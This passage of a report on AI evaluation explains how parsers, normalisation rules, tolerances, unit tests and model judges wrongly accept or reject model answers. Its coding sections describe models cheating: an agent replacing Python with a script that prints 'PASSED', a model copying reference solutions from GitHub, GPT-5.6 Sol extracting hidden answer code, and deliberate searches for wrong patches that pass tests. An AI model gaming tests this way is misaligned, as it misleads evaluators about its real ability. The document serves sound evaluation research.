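To fix this, the researchers trained a small classifier to grade each response from the question, the reference and the full response, without extracting an answer first. They also tried using it only when the parser found nothing. On multiple-choice tests, the parser agreed with the judge on 88.8 per cent of responses. Using the classifier as a fallback raised agreement to only 90.5 per cent, while using it on every response raised it to 97.7 per cent. The fallback helped little because most errors occurred when the parser had found something, and the fallback did not run in those cases. The 97.7 per cent probably overstates the classifier's accuracy,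 because the same judge labelled both its training data and the test data.

### Rankings that change under human judgement

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a European language model, includes a smaller check that relies on human verdicts. It comes partly from the same research groups as *BERT-as-a-Judge*. The developers drew 100 questions from each of four tests and asked three models to answer in the form "the answer is X". They extracted the answers with code written for another model, Apertus. A human annotator then marked all 1,200 responses against the references. In each cell below, the parser's score comes first and the human's second:

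| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80 / 80 | 79 / 85 | 84 / 89 |
| MMLU-Pro | 59 / 59 | 59 / 73 | 56 / 66 |
| GSM8K | 82 / 93 | 59 / 90 | 57 / 92 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 46 / 46 | 54 / 62 | 42 / 50 |

On 100 MMLU questions, the parser scored Gemma one question higher than Qwen, while the human scored it five lower. A one-question lead means little in itself, but the parser and the human marked the same responses, so the choice of questions cannot explain their disagreement about Qwen. The developers found that Gemma followed the requested wording more closely, while other responses put the answer in bold, italics or a box.

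The distortion was larger on GSM8K, where Gemma led Llama by 25 points under the parser and by one point under human judgement. The same problem could affect a comparison before and after training. If Gemma and Qwen had been two checkpoints of one model, the parser would have shown no change on MMLU-Pro, while human judgement would have shown a gain of 14 points.

### An answer rejected for its citation

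A parser can also penalise a model for following instructions. Suppose a developer tests a search agent on the same 100 questions with two prompts, and the agent answers every question correctly both times. The first prompt makes a citation marker optional, and the agent adds one to 60 answers. The second requires the marker, and the agent always adds it. A strict parser keeps the marker as part of the answer, so it returns "Canberra (source 3)" where the reference is "Canberra". The scorer then accepts 40 answers under the first prompt and none under the second.

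True accuracy is 100 per cent under both prompts, so the parser causes the entire 40-point difference in measured accuracy. In the formula for measured accuracy, t is 40 per cent under the first prompt and zero under the second. A score of 0 out of 100 would make most developers check the parser, but a developer who used only the first prompt could easily mistake 40 out of 100 for the result of a hard test.

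### Examples in the prompt

Solved examples in a prompt can change the form of a model's answers without any training. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four categories, with zero to eight examples in the prompt. Their original parser failed on 19.5 per cent of Llama 3.3 70B's responses with no examples and 76 per cent with five. They wrote a more flexible parser, which failed on no more than 2 per cent at any number of examples.

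Dwivedi and Soni measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises a model both for missing articles in a category and for wrongly assigning articles to it. With five examples in the prompt, Llama's average F1 across the categories was 0.256 under the old parser and 0.785 under the new one. Adding the examples appeared to lower F1 by 0.54 under the old parser but by only 0.12 under the new one, so the old parser would have greatly exaggerated the loss. For Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini, they report no parse failures at any number of examples, so the problem depended on the model as well as the prompt.

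The results are good evidence that the parser mattered for this model, but weak evidence about why. Dwivedi and Soni attribute the failures to long-winded responses, and give an example that ends by naming the category "World". But the code they print for the old parser searches for each category name anywhere in the response, so it would have accepted that example. The example is also longer than the 20 tokens they allowed for responses. The old parser would have missed "Science & Technology", because it looked for "Science/Technology", but only 51 of the 200 articles belonged to that category.

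### Asking the model to restate its answer

Telling the model to write only the answer is the simplest way to make extraction easier, but it also stops the model from working through the problem. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave that instruction, average accuracy on GSM8K was 43.1 per cent, compared with 73.6 per cent when the models could reason first.

Jo and colleagues found that the rule used to extract answers could change the ranking of their five models on MMLU. A strict rule that looked for "answer is X" or "Answer: X" put Qwen3-8B first, ahead of the 32-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions. When they allowed more phrasings, such as "X is the answer", the 14-billion-parameter version came first and the 8-billion-parameter version fell to third. They propose letting the model reason first and then asking it for the answer again.

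For example, the rules disagreed on a response from Qwen3-32B that boxed the text of an option as its final answer but left out the option's letter. The strict rule found no answer, while the rule that matched more phrasings extracted one from the middle of the reasoning. A third rule, which took the last single capital letter, returned the C from a unit of measurement.

A method called Answer Regeneration gives the model the original question and its own earlier response, followed by "Answer:", with the model's reasoning mode turned off. For a multiple-choice question, the evaluation program can then compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the option letters instead of searching the text. Compared with the best extraction rule for each model, this raised MMLU scores by 1.2 to 5.0 points. Qwen3-32B gained the most, rising from 82.1 to 87.1 per cent and overtaking Qwen3-14B.

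A higher score doesn't prove that a method extracts answers more accurately. Jo and colleagues also point out that the new ranking places larger Qwen3 models above smaller ones, but they expected this, and choosing a scorer because it confirms expectations is risky. Their better evidence is a check by hand of 300 responses on which the restated and extracted answers disagreed. The restated answer matched the answer the model had reached far more often.

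The method needs another run of the model for every question, and Jo and colleagues acknowledge that the restated answer sometimes differs from one the model had already given explicitly. Restating also lets a model that ran out of tokens choose an option from its unfinished reasoning and earn credit for a problem it didn't complete within the limit. If training taught a model to finish its reasoning on time, a comparison between checkpoints would understate the improvement, because restating would help the original checkpoint more than the trained one.

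## How do normalisation and comparison rules misjudge an extracted answer?

Even when the parser extracts the model's answer exactly, the scorer still has to determine whether it means the same as the reference answer. The same quantity can be written in many ways, and a scorer that recognises too few of them rejects correct answers. It also accepts wrong answers if it ignores real differences.

Some evaluations offer several ways to compare answers. *MATH*, the documentation for a UK government evaluation based on competition mathematics problems, lists a scorer that uses simple text rules, one that uses the computer algebra package SymPy, and a model judge.

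### Comparing text after a clean-up

The simplest method rewrites both answers using a fixed list of rules and checks whether the resulting strings are identical. A typical list deletes spaces and line breaks, removes a full stop at the end, and turns 1/2 into the LaTeX form `\frac{1}{2}`. The original scorer for MATH worked this way. It ignores formatting differences in units, fractions and square roots, as well as superfluous LaTeX, according to AG2's *is equiv*, the documentation for a copy of the scorer in a software framework for AI agents. If the reference is `\frac{1}{2}` and the model writes `\dfrac{1}{2}`, which prints the same fraction larger, the rules turn both into the same string and the scorer correctly accepts the answer.

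Normalisation and comparison rules do no arithmetic, so they reject an answer that equals the reference but is written differently, unless someone has written a rule for that case. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, gives the example of a string comparison that rejects 12 because the reference is 12.0. A string comparison would also reject 4/6 when the reference is 2/3.

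A normalisation rule can also delete information that matters. If it removes units, 10 cm and 10 m both become 10, and a model that got the unit wrong receives full marks. Similarly, if a scorer removes percent signs and also compares the answer with 100 times the reference so that 50% matches 0.5, it will wrongly accept a plain 50 as a probability of 0.5.

The rules also change over time. The changelog in *MATH* lists a correction on 4 May 2026 to how the clean-up handles single dollar signs, which LaTeX uses to mark formulas, so the same responses could score differently before and after that date.

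Answers in words are harder to compare with a reference, because a correct answer may include words that the reference lacks. In *SanSi* (2026), researchers trained a model on short-answer questions, using several versions of a reward. Under one version, the average answer grew from 2.6 to 5.5 words. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 32.5 to 9.6 per cent, yet a separate grader judged 37.0 per cent of answers correct before training and 37.5 per cent afterwards. If the grader was right and every exact match was correct, exact matching accepted 88 per cent of correct answers before training and 26 per cent afterwards.

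After training with another version of the reward, 17.5 per cent of answers contained the reference plus extra words, such as "Dr. Socrates (1935)" for "Dr. Socrates", up from 2.0 per cent before training. The grader accepted 95.6 per cent of these longer answers. It classed very few as hedged, so the model was not raising its chances by listing several guesses. A developer who checked only exact matches would have concluded that training had damaged the model.

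### Choosing a numerical tolerance

The tolerance in a numerical comparison can be absolute or relative. Let x be the model's answer and r the reference. An absolute tolerance of 0.0001 accepts x if |x − r| ≤ 0.0001. A relative tolerance of 0.0001 accepts x if |x − r| ≤ 0.0001 × |r|, so the allowance grows with the reference. Both rules correctly accept 0.333333 for 1/3.

The relative rule fails on large whole numbers. An answer that is wrong by 1 has a relative error of 1/|r|, which is 1 in 10,000 or less once the reference reaches 10,000, so the rule accepts it. At a reference of 1,000,000, the rule accepts answers that are wrong by as much as 100.

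Xin tested this by changing correct answers by 1 and giving them to four scorers, one of which used this relative tolerance. That scorer rejected all 1,081 altered answers whose references were below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose references were 10,000 or more. The other three scorers rejected every altered answer. The relative-tolerance scorer's overall false-positive rate of 16.0 per cent therefore depends on the mix of small and large numbers in the test, and is a poor guide to its performance on another benchmark.

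Xin's scorer was a reference implementation, but AReaL, a working reinforcement-learning system from inclusionAI, compares numbers with the same relative tolerance of 1 in 10,000. A programmer commented in the code that the tolerance significantly affects results for GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. A disabled alternative beside the comment handles whole-number references. It rounds the model's answer and then allows a difference of only 0.0001, so it would reject 10,001 when the reference is 10,000.

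Whole numbers and rounded decimals need different rules, because shrinking the relative tolerance for both can make a scorer reject acceptable roundings. A tolerance of one part in a billion would reject 10,001 for 10,000, but it would also reject 0.333333 for 1/3.

### The CORE-Bench regrading

An overly strict tolerance caused errors in CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents rerun the code behind scientific papers and answer questions about the results. The benchmark's developers ran each task three times by hand and calculated a 95 per cent prediction interval from the results, a range that should contain the result of another run. For three runs, the standard formula gives the mean plus or minus 4.97 standard deviations. This works if the results vary a little. If the code gives the same number each time, the standard deviation is zero, the interval shrinks to a single point, and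 the grader marks any rounded answer wrong.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* appears to give an example, in which the grader rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. The two differ by about 0.005 per cent, so the relative tolerance that let through 10,001 would have correctly accepted this answer.

Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench, and 95 per cent after researchers fixed the grading and used a less restrictive scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and carries out its actions. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, an account by the benchmark's developers, separates the effects of the two changes. Switching to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised the score from 42 to 78 per cent under the old grading. Correcting the grading and removing a faulty task then raised it to 95 per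 cent, accounting for about a third of the 53-point rise.

The tolerance accounted for only part of that third. Some vague task descriptions allowed several valid readings, but the grader accepted only one. The developers marked Opus 4.5's responses to eight affected tasks as correct and removed a ninth task because its data was no longer online. The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists the scores as 77.78 and 95.5 per cent, which correspond to 35 of 45 tasks and 42 of 44. That is seven more passes, but the developers describe eight regraded tasks and do not explain the difference.

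The leaderboard gives a manually corrected score only for Claude Code with Opus 4.5. It lists Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 at 62.22 per cent under automatic grading. Opus 4.5 leads by 15.6 points if both scores are automatic, and by 33.3 points if its manually corrected score is compared with Sonnet 4.5's automatic score.

The faults went unnoticed partly because the best agents scored only about 20 per cent when the benchmark was new. Rejecting correct answers lowers an agent's score by (1 − t)a, where a is its true accuracy and t is the share of correct answers that the scorer accepts, so a rigid scorer can understate large improvements more than small ones. If t is 80 per cent, the score is 4 points too low for an agent with a true accuracy of 20 per cent and 19 points too low for one at 95 per cent. Stronger agents also found valid methods that the developers hadn't anticipated, which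 lowered t.

A comparison can also be wrong by a single symbol, such as > instead of >=. Anthropic describes tasks in which METR, which evaluates AI agents, found this kind of error. The instructions asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models such as Claude that aimed for the stated score lost marks, while models that ignored it did better.

### Comparing expressions by algebra

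Symbolic comparison accepts an answer if its difference from the reference simplifies to zero. Math-Verify adds separate rules for objects such as sets and matrices. It accepts {1, 2, 3, 4} when the reference is {1, 3} ∪ {2, 4}, because both describe the same set. It also accepts ½(p − q) when the reference is (p − q)/2. Zhou's *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* attributes 18.2 points to this kind of equivalence.

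Checking only whether an answer equals the reference is sometimes too lenient. If a problem asks for 17 × 24 and the model answers "17 × 24", a purely symbolic test would accept the answer because its difference from the reference, 408, is zero, even though the model did no multiplication. Unsimplified fractions are less clear-cut. Whether 12/36 deserves credit when the reference is 1/3 depends on whether the question asked for lowest terms.

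The order in which the program receives the two answers can also affect the result. According to Hugging Face, Math-Verify accepts a chain of equations ending in 101 when the reference is 101, but rejects 101 alone when the reference is the chain. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier*, which uses Math-Verify, has a reminder in its comments to put the reference first.

The program first has to translate the text into an expression, which can fail if the notation is unfamiliar. Simplification can also take so long that the scorer reaches its time limit. CAMEL-AI's code reports an error when it cannot parse one of the answers, so a user can tell a failed parse from a wrong answer.

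### Testing scorers with rewritten answers

Xin's audit, published in September 2026, measured how often four scorers reject correct answers, without asking anyone to mark a response. It rewrites a reference answer in a way that cannot change its meaning, such as adding a full stop or replacing `\frac` with `\dfrac`. The rewritten answer must be correct, so any rejection is a proven false negative. The off-by-one test instead alters the answer so that it must be wrong, which makes any acceptance a proven false positive.

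Xin applied 43 kinds of rewriting, in 14 categories, to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts. Most of the references came from GSM8K, MATH and the larger Big-Math collection, and Xin created the other 2,000 because sets and intervals were too rare in those collections to test properly.

The four scorers were:

- **DeepSeek rules**, a string comparison with clean-up rules from DeepSeek's work on mathematics.
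- **The cascade**, which tries exact string comparison, then numerical comparison with a relative tolerance of 1 in 10,000, then SymPy.
- **Math-Verify (LaTeX)**, set to look only for LaTeX expressions.
- **Math-Verify (plain)**, set to look only for plain expressions such as 1/2.

Xin counted a rejection as an error only if the scorer was meant to handle the notation. For example, a string comparison that was not meant to extract boxed answers was not penalised for rejecting one. Deciding what each scorer was meant to handle took some judgement, so Xin published the decisions for others to dispute.

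| Scorer | Correct answers accepted (%) | Coverage (%) | Accepted when it returned a verdict (%) | Accepted, without the made-up references (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek rules | 95.2 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 87.8 |
| Cascade | 87.3 | 87.3 | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| Math-Verify (LaTeX) | 79.9 | 100.0 | 79.9 | 84.1 |
| Math-Verify (plain) | 53.8 | 100.0 | 53.8 | 57.5 |

Acceptance ranged from 53.8 to 95.2 per cent. Xin describes the inputs as identical, but because of the scope rule, the plain configuration's figures come from 22,953 rewritten answers and the LaTeX configuration's from 31,266. Excluding the made-up references narrows the range from about 41 points to 31 and moves the cascade slightly ahead of the DeepSeek rules, although Xin says the order stays the same.

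The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9 per cent of the rewritten answers. Some of these answers used notation outside the plain configuration's scope, such as sets and unreduced fractions, and Xin's counts imply that they accounted for nearly half of the disagreements. On notation within the scope of both configurations, the two still disagreed about 36 per cent of the time.

Most software wouldn't run Math-Verify with either setting. Xin calls the LaTeX configuration the library's default, but according to Hugging Face's documentation, the default looks for both LaTeX and plain expressions. The reward code in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.math_environment* also looks for both in the model's answers. The audit therefore shows how much a setting can matter, but it doesn't measure Math-Verify's error rate as the library is usually run.

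### Full stops and line breaks

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0 per cent of the failures in the LaTeX configuration and 74.1 per cent in the plain one. Both configurations accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break. Xin concludes that most errors come from untidy strings, which are much easier to fix than difficult mathematical notation.

The 93.0 per cent figure depends heavily on the mix of tests, however. Half of the rewritten answers, 15,704 out of 31,266, were in the whitespace and punctuation category. The LaTeX configuration rejected 37.2 per cent of those and a similar share of the rewritten sets, 37.5 per cent, but the audit contained only 634 rewritten sets. On a benchmark with many set-valued answers, sets could cause most of the errors.

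Some of these rejections may also be extraction failures. According to Hugging Face's documentation, Math-Verify can read LaTeX expressions only inside markers such as dollar signs, and Xin doesn't say whether the audit always supplied them.

A model that learned during fine-tuning to leave out the full stop would gain points, just like one that learned to put its answer in the expected box.

### Rejections and missing verdicts

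The DeepSeek rules always returned a verdict but rejected 4.8 per cent of the correct answers. The cascade returned no verdict on 12.7 per cent of them and accepted the rest. Just over half of the missing verdicts came from unreduced fractions, which the cascade could never parse. Better matching rules would help the DeepSeek scorer, while the cascade needs a more robust parser.

The cascade's perfect record when it returned a verdict applies only to correct answers, since this was the scorer that accepted 10,001 for 10,000.

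Xin did not measure any model's benchmark score or train a model, and acknowledges that models don't produce the rewritten forms at equal rates. A model that rarely puts a full stop after its answer could therefore have a false-negative rate well below the audit's. So the audit's rates aren't necessarily a lower bound on the false-negative rate for real responses, though Xin treats them as one because real responses contain other mismatches as well.

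Developers can run a small version of this test on their own scorers. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), which compares methods that spend extra computation on a problem, tested its scorer on six variations of each answer. The scorer accepted all six for all 500 MATH-500 problems and all 1,319 GSM8K problems. The paper concludes that any remaining failures must come from the model. This is too strong, because models can write answers in ways that the six variations don't cover.

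### Re-scoring the Open LLM Leaderboard

In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the maths scorer on its now-inactive Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify and re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models. The correction shows how unevenly one scorer's faults can affect models.

The maths test contained 1,324 of the hardest problems in MATH. The old scorer missed answers that lacked the required closing sentence, and it often failed to translate the answers it did find. It returned nothing for 100%, a matrix, or a pair of intervals joined by a union sign, and it reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to 0. The comparison step also rejected 0.333333 as a match for 1/3, "k = 1" for 1, and {1} ∪ {1, 4} for {1, 4}.

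With Math-Verify, the average score rose by 4.66 points, or about 61 problems per model. The average gain was 8.27 points on algebra and 6.93 on prealgebra, where Hugging Face believes answers are often sets or matrices. Some models gained nearly 90 points on these subjects. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled. DeepSeek models usually put their answers in boxes, which the old scorer couldn't read, so extraction probably explains much of their increase. Hugging Face doesn't say how many points came from each scoring step.

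The rankings changed too. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the maths table, with models derived from Qwen just below them. On the overall leaderboard, which also covered other subjects, the top four models kept their places, but many others rose by 200 places or more.

Hugging Face's documentation reports MATH scores of 13.28 per cent with Math-Verify, 12.88 with Qwen's scorer and 8.02 with the scorer in a widely used evaluation package. It presents Math-Verify as the most accurate of the three. The package's scorer clearly rejected many correct answers, but the higher scores don't prove that Math-Verify was always right, since accepting every answer would give a score of 100 per cent. Hugging Face did not report how many wrong answers Math-Verify accepted. In one of the documentation's own examples, Math-Verify's output for a boxed 41 is given as 4, which is either a typing error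 or a Math-Verify error.

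## How often do unit tests and model judges give the wrong verdict?

Answer matching fails mostly by rejecting correct answers. Unit tests and model judges depend much less on notation, but they accept wrong answers more often and can also reject correct ones.

### How a test can be too weak or too strict

Suppose a problem asks for a function that returns the numbers two lists share, in ascending order and without repeats. Here is a faulty attempt:

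```python
def common(a, b):
    shared = sorted(set(a) & set(b))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The first line of the body sorts the shared numbers correctly, but the second converts the sorted list to a set, which doesn't preserve order, and then back to a list. The code is condensed from a ChatGPT answer to a HumanEval problem, used as an example in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023).

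One faulty function that passed HumanEval's tests was supposed to return the numbers two lists share, in ascending order, but it doesn't sort them. It returns the correct answer, [2, 3, 4], for one of the test inputs, [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4], because Python happens to list those numbers in order. If both lists are [6, 8, 1], it returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8]. HumanEval's tests didn't include a case like this, so the function passed, as some wrong programs will with any finite set of tests.

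A test that requires exactly [2, 3, 4] is fair if the problem specifies that order. If the problem asks only for the shared numbers and doesn't mention order, the test is too strict, because it would reject a function that correctly returns [4, 3, 2].

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relates a task to its tests using three sets of behaviour: T, which the tests check; P, which the prompt requires; and G, which the reference solution implements. The paper assumes that T ⊆ P ⊆ G, so the tests check only things the prompt requires, and the reference solution does everything the prompt requires and perhaps more. A wrong program passes if all its faults are in behaviour that the prompt requires but the tests don't check.

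A test that is too strict violates the first part of this assumption because it checks something in G that is outside P. The reference solution still passes, so running it against its own tests won't reveal the problem.

### Eighty times as many tests

HumanEval had an average of 9.6 tests for each of its 164 problems. Liu and colleagues raised the average to 764.1. They asked ChatGPT for difficult inputs, then generated many more by making small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. They ran the reference solution on each input to get the expected output.

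"Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?" re-scored 26 models on the HumanEval benchmark with an expanded set of tests. It measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs passes. The largest drop in score was between 19.3 and 28.9 per cent, depending on k. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, beat ChatGPT under the expanded tests, although neither had done so under the original ones.

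Extra tests can introduce errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MBPP, another set of short programming problems, in which the original tests accepted 15.3 per cent of the programs that an extended set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of the disputed programs were wrong.

### Searching for wrong patches that pass

Most current coding benchmarks use whole software projects instead of single functions. In SWE-bench, the model receives a bug report or feature request from a real project and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The scorer runs tests from the developers' fix, along with older tests that should still pass. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers checked in 2024.

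Unit tests can also miss faults. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes a task to fix a bug in the algebra package SymPy, which raised an error about imaginary coordinates when there were none. An agent's patch passed the tests, but it also stopped SymPy from raising the error when a coordinate really was imaginary.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how many tasks had tests that would accept a wrong patch if a model deliberately looked for one. The sample was the first 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, minus one whose reference patch didn't work in the test setup. The remaining 49 all came from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so they are not a random sample. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4 saw the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, then proposed up to three patches meant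 to pass the tests without solving the issue.

The first version of the paper reported that a wrong patch passed the tests on 14 of 49 tasks, or 28.6 per cent, and Gupta and Joshi still cite 28.5 per cent. Rajan later ran each passing patch alongside the reference patch and found that the supposedly wrong patches on three of the 14 tasks were correct, which lowers the figure to 11 of 49, or 22.4 per cent. One of the remaining patches had a useful effect only inside the two functions that tested it.

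The rate depends on who is searching and on what counts as wrong:

| Attacking model | Tasks accepting a patch that behaves differently from the reference (%) | Tasks where the difference appears on an input the issue mentions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8 | 21.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference excerpt | 32.0 | 10.2 |

The last column is the safer guide, because a patch that differs from the reference only on other inputs may be a valid alternative.

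These figures describe what the tests would allow. They don't measure the false-positive rate f, the share of a model's wrong answers that the scorer accepts, because a model that is trying to fix a bug may never write the kind of wrong patch that the tests would let through. Rajan looked for an effect on real scores in 134 public SWE-bench submissions. Models had a much higher pass rate on the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit than on other tasks of similar difficulty, but mostly because the exploitable tasks were easier to pass by any means.

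### Wrong patches in ordinary runs

Yao and colleagues audited patches that models had written during ordinary attempts at five coding benchmarks. For each patch that had passed, an AI agent compared the code with the prompt, looked for requirements the code might violate, and wrote new tests for them. It kept a test only if the reference solution passed it. A second agent then checked that the prompt required the tested behaviour.

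Of the 4,487 runs that passed the official tests, 1,545 (34.4 per cent) failed at least one of the new tests. In one of these runs, a program was supposed to produce a smaller compressed file. The official test checked only the file's length, and the program passed by cutting off the end of the file, which made it unreadable.

The audit's corrections lowered the success rate across all 8,862 runs from 50.6 to 33.2 per cent. If the audit was right about every passing run and the official tests were right about every failure, the tests accepted 1,545 of the 5,920 wrong runs, a false-positive rate (f) of about 26 per cent.

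Yao and colleagues' method rejected 43.5 per cent of passing runs on DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks. Rajan, however, probed 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on the same benchmark and confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9 per cent.

The models and runs differed, but the main reason may be the standard of proof. In Rajan's sample, 542 patches (40 per cent) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two model reviewers agreed that 47 of these were wrong. A stricter review confirmed 12, found 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. Rajan describes the 12 as a lower bound, and no person checked them. The true error rate could therefore lie in a wide range, and human review of a random sample of the disputed patches would narrow that range more than another automated audit.

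### Correct patches that fail

Other audits looked for the opposite error. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 59.4 per cent of the tasks.

In 35.5 per cent of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python type hints, but its tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention. A correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked features that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single bug in a SymPy function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.

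The 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests will be common among those. The figure represents about 82 tasks. If the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't choose had no faults, the rate for the full benchmark would be 16.4 per cent.

Tests that are too strict affect some models more than others. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers had considered almost impossible. One of these tasks required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't in the task description. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. A model that has seen the original fix during training can use the names that the tests require. This raises t, the share of correct answers accepted, even if the model is no better at programming.

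OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automated filter to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of the flagged tasks to be broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), while panels of five engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1 per cent). From these figures, OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Neither the researcher nor the panels reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so any broken tasks among them would add to the total.

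Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models scored 80.3 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, so if 30 per cent of its tasks were broken, they must have passed at least a third of those. Some broken tasks had tests that were too weak, which the engineers considered the most common fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

The company that created the benchmark, Scale AI, then repaired it with Reflection AI. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the faults that automated audits had flagged. They repaired 391 tasks and removed 89:

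| Main fault | Tasks repaired or removed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading program or environment | 247 | Rejects correct solutions |
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 141 | Rejects correct solutions |
| Tests miss part of the task | 34 | Accepts incomplete solutions |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 22 | Makes the task too easy |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Rejects correct solutions |
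| Other | 21 | Varies |

The figure of 480 tasks, 66 per cent of the benchmark, overstates how often the scorer was wrong. For 223 of them, the only task-specific change was to grading files, such as a script that ran all of the project's tests when only a few were needed. Such a script can cause a false negative if it runs out of memory, but it often does no harm.

Some weak tests also remained after the repair. Rajan had Sonnet 5.5 try to pass 100 tasks from the new version with wrong patches, and it succeeded on 23.

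The largest audit for false negatives covers SWE-Gym, a set of tasks for training coding agents. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 2,265 tasks without selecting for difficulty. When a model flagged a detail that a test might check too strictly, a coding agent wrote an alternative patch that followed the instructions but differed from the reference on that detail. The audit counted an error only if the tests rejected this patch. It found such errors in 1,091 tasks, or 48 per cent, and two families of models agreed on 963 of them.

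That figure is a share of tasks, not of correct answers. A test that rejects one unusual solution may still accept the solutions most models write, so t could be far higher than 52 per cent.

### Passing by cheating

A model can also pass by interfering with the scorer or finding the solution elsewhere. SWE-Bench Pro originally ran its tests in the same environment the agent had used. Dan and colleagues showed that an agent could leave the project's code untouched, replace the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED", and receive full marks. They also found that one model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to the site, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks.

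Evaluators have to decide how to count runs in which the model cheated, and this choice can affect the result more than anything else in the evaluation. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

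| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but this may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Excluding the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates reliable.

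### How a model judge reaches a verdict

A model judge compares the reference answer with either the full response or an answer that a parser has extracted. A generative judge writes reasoning before its verdict, while a discriminative judge gives the verdict directly.

Matching rules and model judges tend to make opposite errors. A rule accepts an answer only if a specific comparison succeeds, so it rarely accepts a wrong one, but it can reject a correct answer written in different notation. A judge is more flexible about notation, but it responds to the whole text, so a confident explanation or an irrelevant phrase can lead it to accept a wrong answer.

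Gupta and Joshi conclude that model judges generally lean towards acceptance. They cite results from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, in which a judge produced 33.6 per cent false positives and 16.2 per cent false negatives on MATH-500. Like that paper's figure for a rule-based scorer, these may be shares of all responses, which would understate both rates.

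### Rules and judges on the same responses

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches directly in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets used in reinforcement learning and collected two model responses to each problem. GPT-4o labelled all 8,000 responses as correct or incorrect. Two people also labelled 1,000 responses, 200 of them from a separate science dataset, and agreed closely with GPT-4o.

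The study reports recall, the share of correct answers that the scorer accepts (t in the formula), and precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Precision therefore depends on the model's accuracy as well as the scorer's error rates.

On responses from a DeepSeek reasoning model, three rule-based scorers, including Math-Verify, almost never accepted a wrong answer (precision above 99 per cent) but rejected about one correct answer in seven (average recall of 86 per cent). Recall was lowest on the Skywork-OR1 dataset, at 78 per cent.

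Recall was also lower for stronger models, whose correct answers were more often complicated. If training likewise makes more of a model's correct answers complicated, a rule-based scorer will understate the model's improvement.

Huang and colleagues raised recall on Skywork-OR1 from 84 to 92 per cent by adding a model judge to Math-Verify. Math-Verify checked each response first, and the judge checked only the ones it rejected. Overall precision stayed above 98 per cent because Math-Verify's rules had already accepted most of the correct answers.

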